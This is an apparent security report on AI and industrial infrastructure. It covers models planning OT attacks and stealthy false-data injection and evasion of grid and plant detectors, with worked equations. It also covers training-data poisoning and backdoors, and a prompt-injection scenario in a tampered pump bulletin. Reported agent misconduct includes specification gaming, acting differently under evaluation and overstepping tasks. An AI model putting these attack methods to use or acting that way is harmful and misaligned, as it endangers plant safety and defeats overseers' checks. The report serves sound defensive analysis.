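Frenos, a company that sells simulated attacks on industrial networks, tested a narrower task many more times. It put 10 unnamed models through nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to plan a complete attack on an industrial system, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). The models received an objective and information about the target, and had to work out the steps to achieve the objective. They did not carry out the plans.

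Three frontier models, meaning models the researchers considered among the most capable available, succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. Three other frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the strongest foreign one succeeded in 36.2 per cent of attempts and the strongest American one in 5.2 per cent. The foreign model did better than three of the frontier models, so a reviewer cannot judge a model's danger from its general reputation.

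A low success rate offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If a model succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At a success rate of 36.2 per cent, five attempts would give about an 89 per cent chance of at least one sound plan. At 5.2 per cent, 20 attempts would give about a 66 per cent chance. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may repeat the same error about a system every time. The attacker must also recognise the sound plan among the bad ones, which takes either expertise or a trial on the real plant.

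The researchers in the Frenos test gave the models information about the target, which made the task easier than a real attack, where gathering that information may be the hardest part. But they guided the models with a fairly simple program, and Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said a better one might have improved the results.

The security company Forescout looked at a single controller in far more detail. Its researchers had already built an attack that let them run their own code on one model of WAGO PLC. They asked Claude to adapt the attack to a similar model, and gave it the original attack, the second controller's software and the device itself. The results, published in September 2026, fall well short of Booz Allen's.

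Claude succeeded, but only after a researcher steered it away from dead ends and supplied missing technical context. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in usage fees. Cybersecurity Dive gave eight hours as the total time needed to get working code, but that excludes the earlier work of confirming that the controller was vulnerable. Once Claude solved the main problem, it produced two working versions of the attack in 12 minutes. The researchers then tried to extend the attack, and Claude wrote code that permanently disabled the controller.

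Forescout conceded that, without AI, the same researcher might have done the job faster, more cheaply and without damaging the controller. One attack on one device does not show how common such difficulties are. The result also dates quickly, because the most capable model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026 and stronger models were available by September.

### The UK's simulated networks

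The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how these abilities change over time, using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Its study *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The researchers also varied how much computing each model could use per attempt.

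Each tenfold increase in computing improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. An attacker can therefore get further by spending more, without becoming more skilled, although each further gain of the same size costs ten times as much as the one before.

Two newer models have since gone further. In April 2026 AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could complete simulated multi-step network intrusions from start to finish without human help. The simulated networks contain vulnerabilities for the models to find, and a well-maintained plant may have fewer.

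AISI also measured how long such abilities take to become freely available. In July 2026 it reported that an open-weight model performed about as well on its cyber tests as leading models from four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Companies behind closed models can refuse requests and suspend accounts, but nobody can do that to a person who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. The leading models' ability to attack infrastructure is therefore a guide to what many more people may be able to do within a year.

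### Faster attacks, or different attackers?

CISA's alert states most clearly the view that AI mainly accelerates existing attacks. The agency wrote that agentic frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers or the vulnerabilities they target. Dragos and the UK's cyber centre reached similar conclusions, and Booz Allen's models made substantial progress using default passwords. An operator that accepts this view can keep its existing list of weaknesses and safeguards but has to fix problems sooner.

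Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, draws a different conclusion from the same speed, Help Net Security reported. He thinks a small utility with an unusual system can no longer hope that nobody will bother to understand it. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced automated scans that were much the same for every organisation. Agents are cheap enough to use for studying an obscure organisation's own software, forgotten websites and old code.

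These positions conflict less than they appear to. CISA wrote that the frameworks increase the number of organisations attacked and the variety of routes tried, and it had signed the August advisory on the reduced need for expertise. Less skilled people can become able to use a technique even if the technique hasn't changed. In Mexico, someone who apparently knew little about OT reached the login page of an industrial gateway. However, Roth's argument still rests largely on costs, and no agency has published figures on how many small operators have been targeted in this way.

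Sources disagree more sharply over how much the difficulty of industrial processes still protects operators. An attacker who gets into a controller also needs to know which valve to open, when to open it, and how the safety equipment will respond. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats this knowledge as the main remaining barrier. The security company Kaspersky predicts that the barrier will erode, because industrial firms are putting their OT problems into public AI models and attackers may eventually benefit from what accumulates there. Booz Allen's test provides some evidence that models can work out such things by themselves. One model used network traffic to identify a protective relay, a device that cuts the power when it senses an electrical fault, and marked it as critical to safety. However, moving a robotic arm in a laboratory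 is much easier than causing a specific kind of damage in a working refinery.

Attackers can also do damage without meaning to. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service, as Sabin noted. Forescout's researchers were skilled and still lost their controller. A less skilled person using the same model might disable a pump while only trying to look around, and a lack of process knowledge would make that accident more likely. Reviewers would miss this risk if they rated such an attacker as harmless for being unable to plan a disaster.

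CISA's claim that the vulnerabilities stay the same is also weaker than it seems. According to Forescout, Google reported in May 2026 what it believed was the first real attack to use an AI-written exploit for a previously unknown flaw. In Forescout's own test, Claude pointed to what may be another unreported flaw while looking for a known one. But in a separate Booz Allen comparison, all nine frontier models scored zero on a real, unseen flaw in a large piece of software, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Attackers do not need unknown flaws, however. Google has found them using AI to study security patches, work out what each one repairs, and attack machines that do not have it yet. Plants are exposed to this because a flaw becomes known on the day its patch appears, but their engineers need to test the patch before installing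 it.

Defenders can also use AI to work faster. Scientists at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory use it to reconstruct complex attacks in minutes instead of weeks, so that security staff can check whether their defences would stop them, according to PNNL (2026). Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes the laboratory using Claude in this way on a simulated water treatment plant. Small operators are poorly placed to benefit. John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, told SC Media that a typical Midwestern water utility has one IT person who looks after everything from email to the PLCs. That person may not see an alert for hours, whereas the Booz Allen run took 16 minutes.

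A state group such as Volt Typhoon already had skill and patience, so AI mostly lets it work on more targets at once, and a capability rating of "very high" is already the top of the scale. The evidence justifies raising the ratings for hacktivists and small criminal groups more, especially at operators with controllers exposed to the internet or a weakly protected link between office and plant networks. An operator with neither weakness has less reason to raise its overall rating, because the attacks in the agencies' warnings still depend mostly on weaknesses that an operator can fix.

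## Weaknesses in models trained on plant data

Infrastructure operators use predictive models to forecast equipment faults, such as pump failures, and demand for power or water. They also use anomaly detectors, which learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when readings depart from it. Engineers train these models on records from the plant's own sensors and then feed them live readings from the same sensors. An attacker can tamper with the records or the live readings. Changing a password can close a route into the plant, but it does not protect a model from false data sent by a sensor the operator trusts. Someone who obtains a copy of a model may also learn about the plant from it.

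### False sensor data

The classic attack on sensor data comes from research on power grids and targets an ordinary statistical calculation. A control centre does not measure everything its staff need to know about a grid, so software infers the rest from meter readings. Staff use the result of this process, called state estimation, to decide, for example, whether a generator should produce more. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in a 2009 paper how an attacker can mislead this software without triggering its check for bad readings, and they expanded the paper in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011).

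The attacker has to know how the grid is currently connected and must control the readings of some of its meters. In the simplified grid model that Liu and colleagues used, the readings follow the equation

z = Hx + e.

Here z is the list of meter readings, and x is the state of the grid, given by the voltage angles that determine where power flows. H is a table of numbers that engineers derive from the layout and electrical properties of the lines, and e is the small meter errors. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings and calculates what the meters should have shown, Hx̂. The residual is the difference, z − Hx̂. If its length exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data.

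The attacker picks an error c to put into the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. Because the estimate depends linearly on the readings, it moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the old residual, so readings that passed the check before the attack still pass.

The effect appears in a grid where substation A supplies substations B and C, and a third line joins B to C. Let x₁ be the difference in voltage angle between A and B, and x₂ the difference between A and C, in units chosen so that the flow on each line in megawatts equals the angle difference between its ends. The meters on lines A–B, A–C and B–C should then read x₁, x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the genuine readings disagree slightly because of meter errors.

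| | A–B | A–C | B–C | Estimate (x₁, x₂) | Length of residual | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 50 | 80 | 33 | (49, 81) | 1.7 | Passes |
| Attacker adds 30 to one meter | 80 | 80 | 33 | (69, 91) | 19.1 | Fails |
| Attacker adds Hc, with c = (30, 0) | 80 | 80 | 3 | (79, 81) | 1.7 | Passes |

In the last row, the control room sees 79 megawatts on a line that carries about 50. If the line's limit is 70, staff may reroute power to relieve an overload that does not exist. With a negative c, the attacker could hide a real overload. Staff see consistent readings and no alarm in either case.

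An attacker in this example needs to control any two of the three meters, so the operator can prevent the attack by protecting two of them. In larger grids, an attacker who can choose the meters may need only a small share. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 buses (points where lines meet), Liu and colleagues could usually insert a chosen error into one state variable by changing 10 of 1,122 meters. They considered the necessary access hard to get because the grid's layout changes with maintenance and breakdowns, companies keep the current version in guarded control centres, and many meters are in protected substations. They also thought experienced staff might notice something wrong.

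Later work has weakened the first of these obstacles. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who has no map of the grid but can read and change some of its sensors. A program learns from those sensors' past readings how power and voltage vary together, and generates false readings that fit the pattern. The researchers used the 300-bus grid with sensors at 87 buses, and scaled its demand to a year of hourly figures from a US grid operator.

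Ten machine-learning detectors missed 84 per cent of the attacked hours on average, and the standard residual check missed 83 per cent. The strongest detector, which also checks readings against the physics of the grid, missed 74 per cent, although its training data included examples of this attack. An attacker with only nine sensor sites still escaped the detectors 82 per cent of the time. The false readings barely changed the estimate of total demand, with over- and underestimates averaging about 15 megawatts each, so staff who checked only the total would have noticed little. But the readings put demand in the wrong places, by amounts that added up to 22 per cent of the total. The study did not simulate how the grid company would respond, so it shows that the attack can distort the company's picture of the grid, but not whether it would cause a blackout.

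Other checks can catch some of these attacks. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, simulated the more exact estimation method that control centres use, on grids of 14 and 118 buses. An attacker with complete knowledge shifted one voltage angle by 4 degrees without changing the standard test statistic, which stayed at 43.6. Attackers with partial knowledge did poorly against a simpler version of the test because their changes were large and inconsistent.

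Hoque and colleagues then tried two checks on how the estimates behave. One predicts the next estimate from the recent trend. It caught sudden changes, but when the attacker moved the angle by only 0.02 degrees per step, the prediction adapted to the attack and the check caught 10 per cent of cases. The other learns which combinations of angles occur in normal operation. It caught every slow attack on the small grid, but only 48 per cent at the slowest speed on the larger one. An attacker who coordinates changes at many buses could also imitate a normal combination.

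Monitoring network traffic can miss attacks that change the values in messages. On real grid traffic, a detector that used message types and timing, but not the values, caught 87 per cent of one attack and 98 per cent of another that disturbed the pattern of messages. It caught only 11 to 35 per cent of three attacks that changed the values. It also raised about six false alarms per eight-hour shift, which Hoque and colleagues considered too many for a real control room.

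### Evasion

In an evasion attack, someone alters the input of a working model so that it gives the wrong answer. The target may be an anomaly detector that sorts readings into "normal" and "attack", or a fault detector that sorts bearings into "healthy" and "worn". If *f* is the detector and x now stands for the list of readings, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

*f*(x + δ) ≠ *f*(x), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i.

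The limit ε keeps each change to a reading too small to notice. The attacker must control live readings before they reach the detector, and needs either a copy of the detector or a good guess at how it responds.

Many small changes to the readings can add up inside the detector. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 40 readings by 1 or −1, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 3. An attack on the plant produces a total of 5. If the attacker also moves every reading by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 40 × 0.1 = 4, to 1. The detector raises no alarm, and each reading still looks plausible to the operator.

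Researchers developed many of these techniques on images, where an attacker can change every pixel independently, but plant readings constrain one another. If more water flows into a tank than out of it, the level has to rise, so a false level reading that contradicts the flow meters may look suspicious. The attacker also has to reach each sensor's connection and keep up the deception for as long as the attack lasts. Meanwhile, a controller that receives the false value may act on it and change the process.

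Some simple ways of hiding an attack fail when the attacker controls only part of the monitored data. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on industrial intrusion detection, cites a finding by Erba and colleagues that replaying recordings of normal operation worked poorly once an attacker controlled less than 95 per cent of the monitored values. More selective methods need control of far fewer values. The same paper reports that Zizzo and colleagues hid attacks on a water treatment system by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors.

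Hoque and colleagues tested a grid detector against a simulated attacker that could create only readings the grid could really produce. The detector's recall (the share of attacks it catches) still fell to 26 per cent. When they trained it on similar attacks, recall rose to 53 per cent. The simulated attacker could try many versions and see how suspicious the detector rated each one. A real intruder would need access to the detector or a close copy to do that.

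Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, tested evasion on a small physical liquid-mixing system they built with a Siemens PLC and an industrial firewall. They trained attack software by trial and error to disturb the process at well-chosen moments. The goal was to wear out equipment and spoil the product slowly without alerting the detectors, which were five types of neural network. An operator might mistake the extra repairs and poorer quality for the effects of ordinary wear.

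The more the attacker knew about how the detector worked, the more the detector's recall fell. The drop was 17 to 28 per cent with no knowledge, 29 to 69 per cent with partial knowledge, and up to 99.95 per cent with full knowledge. In every case the attacker already had a hostile PLC or input device, or could tamper with the traffic between them. The researchers did not test detectors that apply fixed physical rules, which might have caught attacks that the neural networks missed. They expect the attack to work best in processes such as blending and filtration, where small delays are normal, and less well in fast machinery.

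The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers create disguised attacks and add them to the training data. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), using data from SWaT, a working water treatment plant in Singapore that serves as a research testbed. The plant treats about five gallons a minute, and its 51 sensors and actuators recorded 36 staged attacks over four days. The retrained detector was 95 per cent accurate.

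That figure overstates how well the detector finds attacks. Only 12 per cent of the test records came from attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 88 per cent accurate. The researchers also made their disguised attacks by altering records from the same data they used for the test, so the result is weak evidence about new kinds of attack.

Randomised smoothing, another defence, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote of the results. Against an adaptive attacker, it raised the F1 score of one of Hoque and colleagues' detectors from 0.67 to 0.80, where 1 means no missed attacks or false alarms. But the detector then raised a false alarm in 9.1 per cent of normal half-second periods, about once every five or six seconds. CISA warns that false alarms distract staff and can cause unnecessary shutdowns, so a defence that works in a laboratory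 may be unusable in a control room.

### Data poisoning, backdoors and drift

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the records a model learns from. Engineers may collect these records from the historian, alarm logs and old sensor files, then process them on ordinary workstations. The attacker needs to change the data at only one of these points. Poisoning can also happen by accident, for example when someone exports a month of "normal" data without noticing that it includes an attack.

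An anomaly detector that learns only from normal operation treats everything in its training records as normal. If those records include an attack, the detector may learn to accept similar attacks. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, used SWaT data to measure this effect on 11 detectors. They assumed an attacker who knew which sensor readings the detectors used and could add records to the training data, but could not alter the test data. They added attack records equal to 1 to 10 per cent of the number of normal records. For most of the detectors, one per cent was about 2,800 records, or roughly 46 minutes of readings.

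An LSTM autoencoder, a type of neural network, had the best score on clean data, but its score fell from 0.88 to 0.44 at 1 per cent contamination. Three detectors that compare each reading with its closest neighbours in the training data lost even more in their worst case, while four that rely on broader patterns lost less than 0.07. The table shows four of the 11 detectors.

| Detector | What it measures | Attacks missed after clean training | F1 score after clean training | Largest fall in F1 after poisoning |
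|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | How badly a neural network reconstructs 30 successive readings | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training record | 23% | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Principal component analysis | Distance from the main patterns in the training data | 31% | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random divisions of the data isolate a reading | 42% | 0.73 | 0.00 |

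The isolation forest resists poisoning but misses 42 per cent of attacks even with clean data. Principal component analysis is a better compromise in this test, but the researchers used only one plant's data and tuned some detectors more thoroughly than others. They also tested milder corruption, small random errors in normal records, which had little effect.

Poisoning does not raise an alarm. The operator can discover it by testing the trained model on clean records of known attacks, as Ozbek and colleagues did, but few operators have many such records from their own plant. If the test data come from the same corrupted archive, the test may miss the problem. Simple precautions are to restrict who can change the archive, keep an untouched copy, and check maintenance and incident logs for unusual periods before training. These precautions fail if the attacker was already in the plant when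 the sensors recorded the data.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes a model fail only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, an attacker could add training records in which worn bearings are labelled "healthy" whenever one temperature sensor shows a particular sequence of values. The model learns this exception along with the real signs of wear. It still passes tests that lack the trigger, so clean test data offer much less protection than against ordinary poisoning. To use the backdoor, the attacker must later produce the trigger in the live readings. Ozbek and colleagues did not test backdoors, so the detectors that resisted poisoning in their test may not resist a backdoor.

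Operators may also mistake poisoning for ordinary drift. Hoque and colleagues found that a detector's score can fall without any attacker. On paired recordings of network traffic and grid measurements, their detector scored 0.93 when its training data came from throughout the recordings. When they trained it only on earlier records and tested it on later ones, it scored 0.88 on average and 0.77 in the worst period, even though each recording lasted only minutes. In Ozbek and colleagues' test, poisoning lowered some detectors' scores by between 0.07 and 0.18. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but an operator who saw a drop of that size could not tell from the score whether poisoning or drift had caused it.

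Models are usually retrained on recent data to correct for drift, but this is also how poisoned records get into them. If an attacker changes readings slowly enough, the model may learn each false value as normal, much as the trend check on the grid adapted to the slow attack. Statistical drift monitoring can show that the data have changed, but not who or what changed them.

Physical evidence can help tell drift from tampering. If a utility has fitted new impellers and a technician's handheld instrument confirms the new vibration readings, drift is the likely explanation. If the logs show no change to the pump and the handheld readings differ from the fixed sensor's, staff have reason to suspect a faulty sensor or tampering. CISA advises operators to train staff in this kind of cross-checking, using other sensors or their own senses. It works less well for a load forecaster, because nobody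 can inspect a whole city's demand by hand. It is also less reliable if an attacker times the poisoning to coincide with a real change at the plant.

### Process data that stays in the model

Measurements such as pressure, flow and voltage can reveal what an organisation does and when. Some lose much of their value within hours, but CISA warns that if an operator trains a model on them, they may remain accessible, or stored "statistically", for longer. Without changing anything in the plant, a person who obtains the model or can question it at length might then recover information that the operator thought it had deleted.

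How much training data a model retains depends on its type. A nearest-neighbours detector keeps training records to measure distances to them, so a copy of the detector contains actual plant readings. Principal component analysis keeps averages and typical patterns, which reveal less about any particular hour. A neural network spreads what it has learned across its internal settings, and an outsider may find it hard to extract a specific reading. Even general patterns could be useful to an attacker, however. A water demand forecaster might show when a military base is busy, and a model that records how readings usually vary together would contain what Islam and colleagues' attack software needed to learn.

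The operator would probably not notice a leak, because the plant and the model would keep working normally. CISA advises operators not to share sensitive data with models, especially those hosted by outside companies. It also recommends contracts that specify where vendors store operational data and whether they may train on it. An operator can also choose a model type that does not keep raw records, or delete the model along with the data. These measures depend on knowing where every copy is. If a vendor has already used the data to improve a product for other customers, deleting the operator's own copy does not remove the information.

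### How realistic the assumed access is

To feed a model false sensor data or carry out an evasion attack, an attacker needs access to the sensors and controllers or to the connections between them and the model. Attackers have already gained such access. Those in the August 2026 advisory wrote data to Siemens controllers, and Dragos reported a group in the control loops of US utilities. But coordinating false readings at nine substations is a much larger undertaking than writing to one exposed controller.

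An attacker who controls a PLC could also stop the pump without deceiving any model. Deceiving the model helps an attacker who wants damage to build up unnoticed or wants staff to take the wrong action. This approach suits a patient state group better than a hacktivist who wants publicity. The weakness is also more serious where software acts on a model's output without a person checking it.

An attacker can start further from the machinery when poisoning or stealing a model. Training records often pass through the site's historian or office computers, and Volt Typhoon and the intruder at the Mexican water utility both got into office networks. An attacker who poisons the data cannot choose when the attack takes effect, because the data have no effect until the operator retrains the model. The attacker may also not know which records the engineers will use.

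Thapa and colleagues point out that AI security research often assumes transparent models and offline tests, whereas operators have to run closed vendor products without interruption. Closed products make it harder for an intruder to learn how a detector works, but they also keep the operator's own staff from examining it. If a vendor sells the same detector to many plants, an attacker may be able to buy a copy and practise on it. For such a detector, Pasikhani and colleagues' results for an attacker with partial knowledge are a more cautious guide than their lower figures for an attacker with no knowledge. The lower figures fit better where an operator has built its own detector and kept the model and its training data private.

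## Weaknesses in language-model assistants, agents and their supply chain

An attacker may be able to mislead a language-model assistant just by writing something it will read, whereas misleading a model that forecasts pump failures requires tampering with sensor readings or training records. Assistants, and the AI agents built on the same models, rely on documents, software and online services from outside the organisation, and an attacker can tamper with any of these.

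### A tampered service bulletin

Suppose a water utility gives its technicians an assistant. The utility loads manuals, repair records and the pump manufacturer's service bulletins into a document store. When a technician asks a question, a search program finds the passages that match it best and sends them to a language model along with the question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

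The genuine bulletin requires staff to stop the pump if vibration exceeds 7 millimetres per second. An attacker breaks into the manufacturer's website and changes the figure to 11, and the utility downloads the altered file with its monthly updates. Weeks later, a technician measures 9 and asks the assistant whether the pump can run until the weekend. The search program finds the altered passage, and the model answers that 9 is within the manufacturer's limit and cites the bulletin. The technician opens the bulletin, sees the limit of 11 and leaves the pump running, and the bearing fails two days later.

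The model worked as designed here, because it accurately repeated a false document. The attacker could instead leave the correct limit in place and add a line in white type on a white background, telling any AI system that reads the file to treat readings up to 11 as normal. A technician who opened the bulletin would see the right figure, but the model might follow the hidden line. This second attack is a prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a language model will read it and treat it as an instruction. Security specialists call the injection indirect when the attacker has no access to the assistant and plants the text in something the assistant will read.

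A model that always ignored instructions in documents would not follow the hidden line but would still repeat the false limit. A technician who checked the cited source would catch the wrong answer caused by the hidden line, but not the false limit. Comparing the file with a copy the manufacturer sent by another route would reveal both changes, unless the attacker had altered that copy too.

Deleting the bulletin may not end the problem. In the grid scenario that Thapa and colleagues describe, other tools and automated workflows reuse the wrong information, which delays containment and complicates recovery. At the water utility, the technician might paste the assistant's answer into a work order. The document store would then hold a second copy of the false limit, and that copy would look like the utility's own practice.

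### Why instructions and data mix

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens t₁ to tₙ, it calculates how probable each possible next token is:

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ).

The model receives the developer's instructions, the technician's question and the bulletin as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where the bulletin begins and train the model to ignore commands inside it, but the marks are also just tokens. Nothing in the model's calculation prevents a sentence in the bulletin from influencing the answer as an instruction would.

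*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with a much older weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form on a website, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Current language models do not separate instructions from data in this way, so David C concluded that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection. The argument would not apply to a future design that did keep the two apart.

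David C suggests thinking of a language model as a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". A reviewer should therefore judge the impact of an injection by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. If the assistant only answers questions, the worst result is a wrong answer that somebody believes. If it can change settings in a plant system, the reviewer has to assume an attacker could change them.

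### How often prompt injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, across 41 scenarios where agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 per cent of attempts. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

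Gray Swan, the company that runs the competition, has repeated it several times in 2026 with the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and major model developers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the attackers try to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise systems or make unintended payments. The competition covers office and software tasks, so its results provide little direct evidence about agents that work with industrial equipment.

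Newer models resist prompt injection better, but they differ widely. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, cites July 2026 results from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
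| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Anthropic published these figures, and its own models took the first four places. In September it reported that its newer Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on a similar external benchmark. Developers have released other models since, so an operator needs the figure for the exact version it uses. OpenAI's result barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a utility cannot assume that an upgrade will help.

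An agent's vulnerability to attack can depend as much on its environment as on its model. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported. When it worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without added safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some scenarios probably resisted every attack. Control-room software is also graphical, so an agent that had to operate it by reading the screen and clicking would be in the more vulnerable setting.

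Attackers in a competition can usually see the result of an attempt and try again, but someone who plants a bulletin on a manufacturer's website may never learn how an assistant responded, which makes the attack harder to refine. However, one bulletin can reach many utilities. If 500 assistants each read it once, and each had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of following its hidden instruction (Opus 5's rate on a single attempt), the probability of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. In practice, many of the assistants would run on the same model, so their responses would be correlated, and the attack would be more likely than under independence to fail nearly everywhere or to work at many utilities at once.

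Developers mainly defend against prompt injection by training models to give priority to genuine instructions, marking outside text as data, and running programs that look for injection attempts. All of these can make attacks less likely to succeed. David C is more doubtful about filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. David C also advises buyers to be wary of any product whose maker promises to stop prompt injection. Logging can also help catch an attacker, who will probably need several tries and may leave a trail of failed tool calls.

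### Agents with too much permission

The harm a successful injection can cause depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States address this problem in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

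The agencies illustrate privilege risk with an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. For convenience, its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when the agent starts work. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs record these actions as a trusted agent's normal work, so the fraud goes unnoticed for longer. A utility could make the same mistake by giving an agent that orders spare parts access to the maintenance schedule or the historian.

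Design and configuration can make excessive permissions worse. Some systems check what an agent may do when it starts, then reuse the result for every later request. An attacker who takes over part of the system can use that old approval for actions that should have needed a new check. Programmers have long known that checking each request separately prevents this.

Another of the agencies' scenarios, which they class as a behaviour risk, also involves permissions. An agent that installs software updates has permission to write to every part of the company's computers. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The system checked only the agent's rights. However the model interpreted the request, the system should have refused to delete the logs because the insider had no right to delete them.

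Other behaviour risks arise without an attacker. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require restarts. The agencies call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Removing the agent's permission to change update settings would prevent this, but nobody can list every such shortcut in advance. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so good test results are weaker evidence than they would be for a valve or a relay.

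Agents can make it hard to establish who or what is accountable for a failure. One agent may plan a task, a second look up information and a third carry out the work, each within its own limits. If the result is a wrong order or a bad setting, investigators may be unable to tell which step caused it. The logs can be long and repetitive, some tools act outside the monitored system, and repeating the same request may lead to a different action. This could also be a legal problem, since CISA notes that regulations may require an audit trail of decisions made with AI.

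All the agencies' examples are invented scenarios, and they give no figures on how often such failures occur. However, the break-ins by AI agents under test in the summer of 2026 support their warning that agents can go beyond their task. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work, but they also observe that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. Some operators would therefore have to take tasks away from agents they already use to follow the advice.

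### Documents, models and tools from outside

Once an attacker corrupts a document store, the next relevant question can bring up the false passage, without any retraining. This damage is easier to undo than data poisoning, because staff can delete the document, whereas removing the effect of a bad record from a trained model usually means training it again.

The main question for a reviewer is who can add text to the store. A utility may guard its manuals carefully and still load incident tickets, which any contractor can write, or emails, which anyone can send. An assistant with web search draws on an even wider group of authors. Ordinary controls help, such as restricting who may add documents and recording each one's source, but not when a trusted supplier sends a false document, as with the bulletin.

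Document stores are also targets for theft. CISA lists network diagrams, equipment inventories and control logic among the data most valuable to attackers, partly because such data stay useful for years. An engineering assistant works best when all of this is in one searchable place. If the assistant retrieves documents without checking the user's permissions, it gives every user the same access as the most trusted engineer. This is an ordinary access-control flaw that programmers can fix.

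The AI supply chain, according to Thapa and colleagues, includes training data and the people who label it, the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), software libraries, cloud services, hardware and update channels. A flaw in one widely used component can affect organisations that are otherwise unconnected.

Many weaknesses in this chain are familiar from other software. Some model files use a Python format called pickle, which can run a program when someone opens the file, so opening a downloaded model could install malware. Formats that store only numbers remove this danger. In December 2022 an attacker published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI. For several days, people who installed a test version of the library on Linux could receive the attacker's package, which copied files and access keys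 from their computers. Attackers had already used the same method against software unrelated to AI.

Agents make some of these attacks easier. The joint guidance warns of attackers who publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's, and of agents that load new software while they work. An agent chooses tools partly by reading their descriptions, and the agencies note that tools with persuasive descriptions are chosen more often. A tool also returns text to the model, which its maker can use for prompt injection.

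Backdoors are harder to deal with, and in a language model the trigger can be any phrase. Checking the model file's origin shows that nobody altered it after the supplier released it, but not what the supplier trained into it. Operators cannot test every phrase, so they have to defend against backdoors by limiting what the model's output can do.

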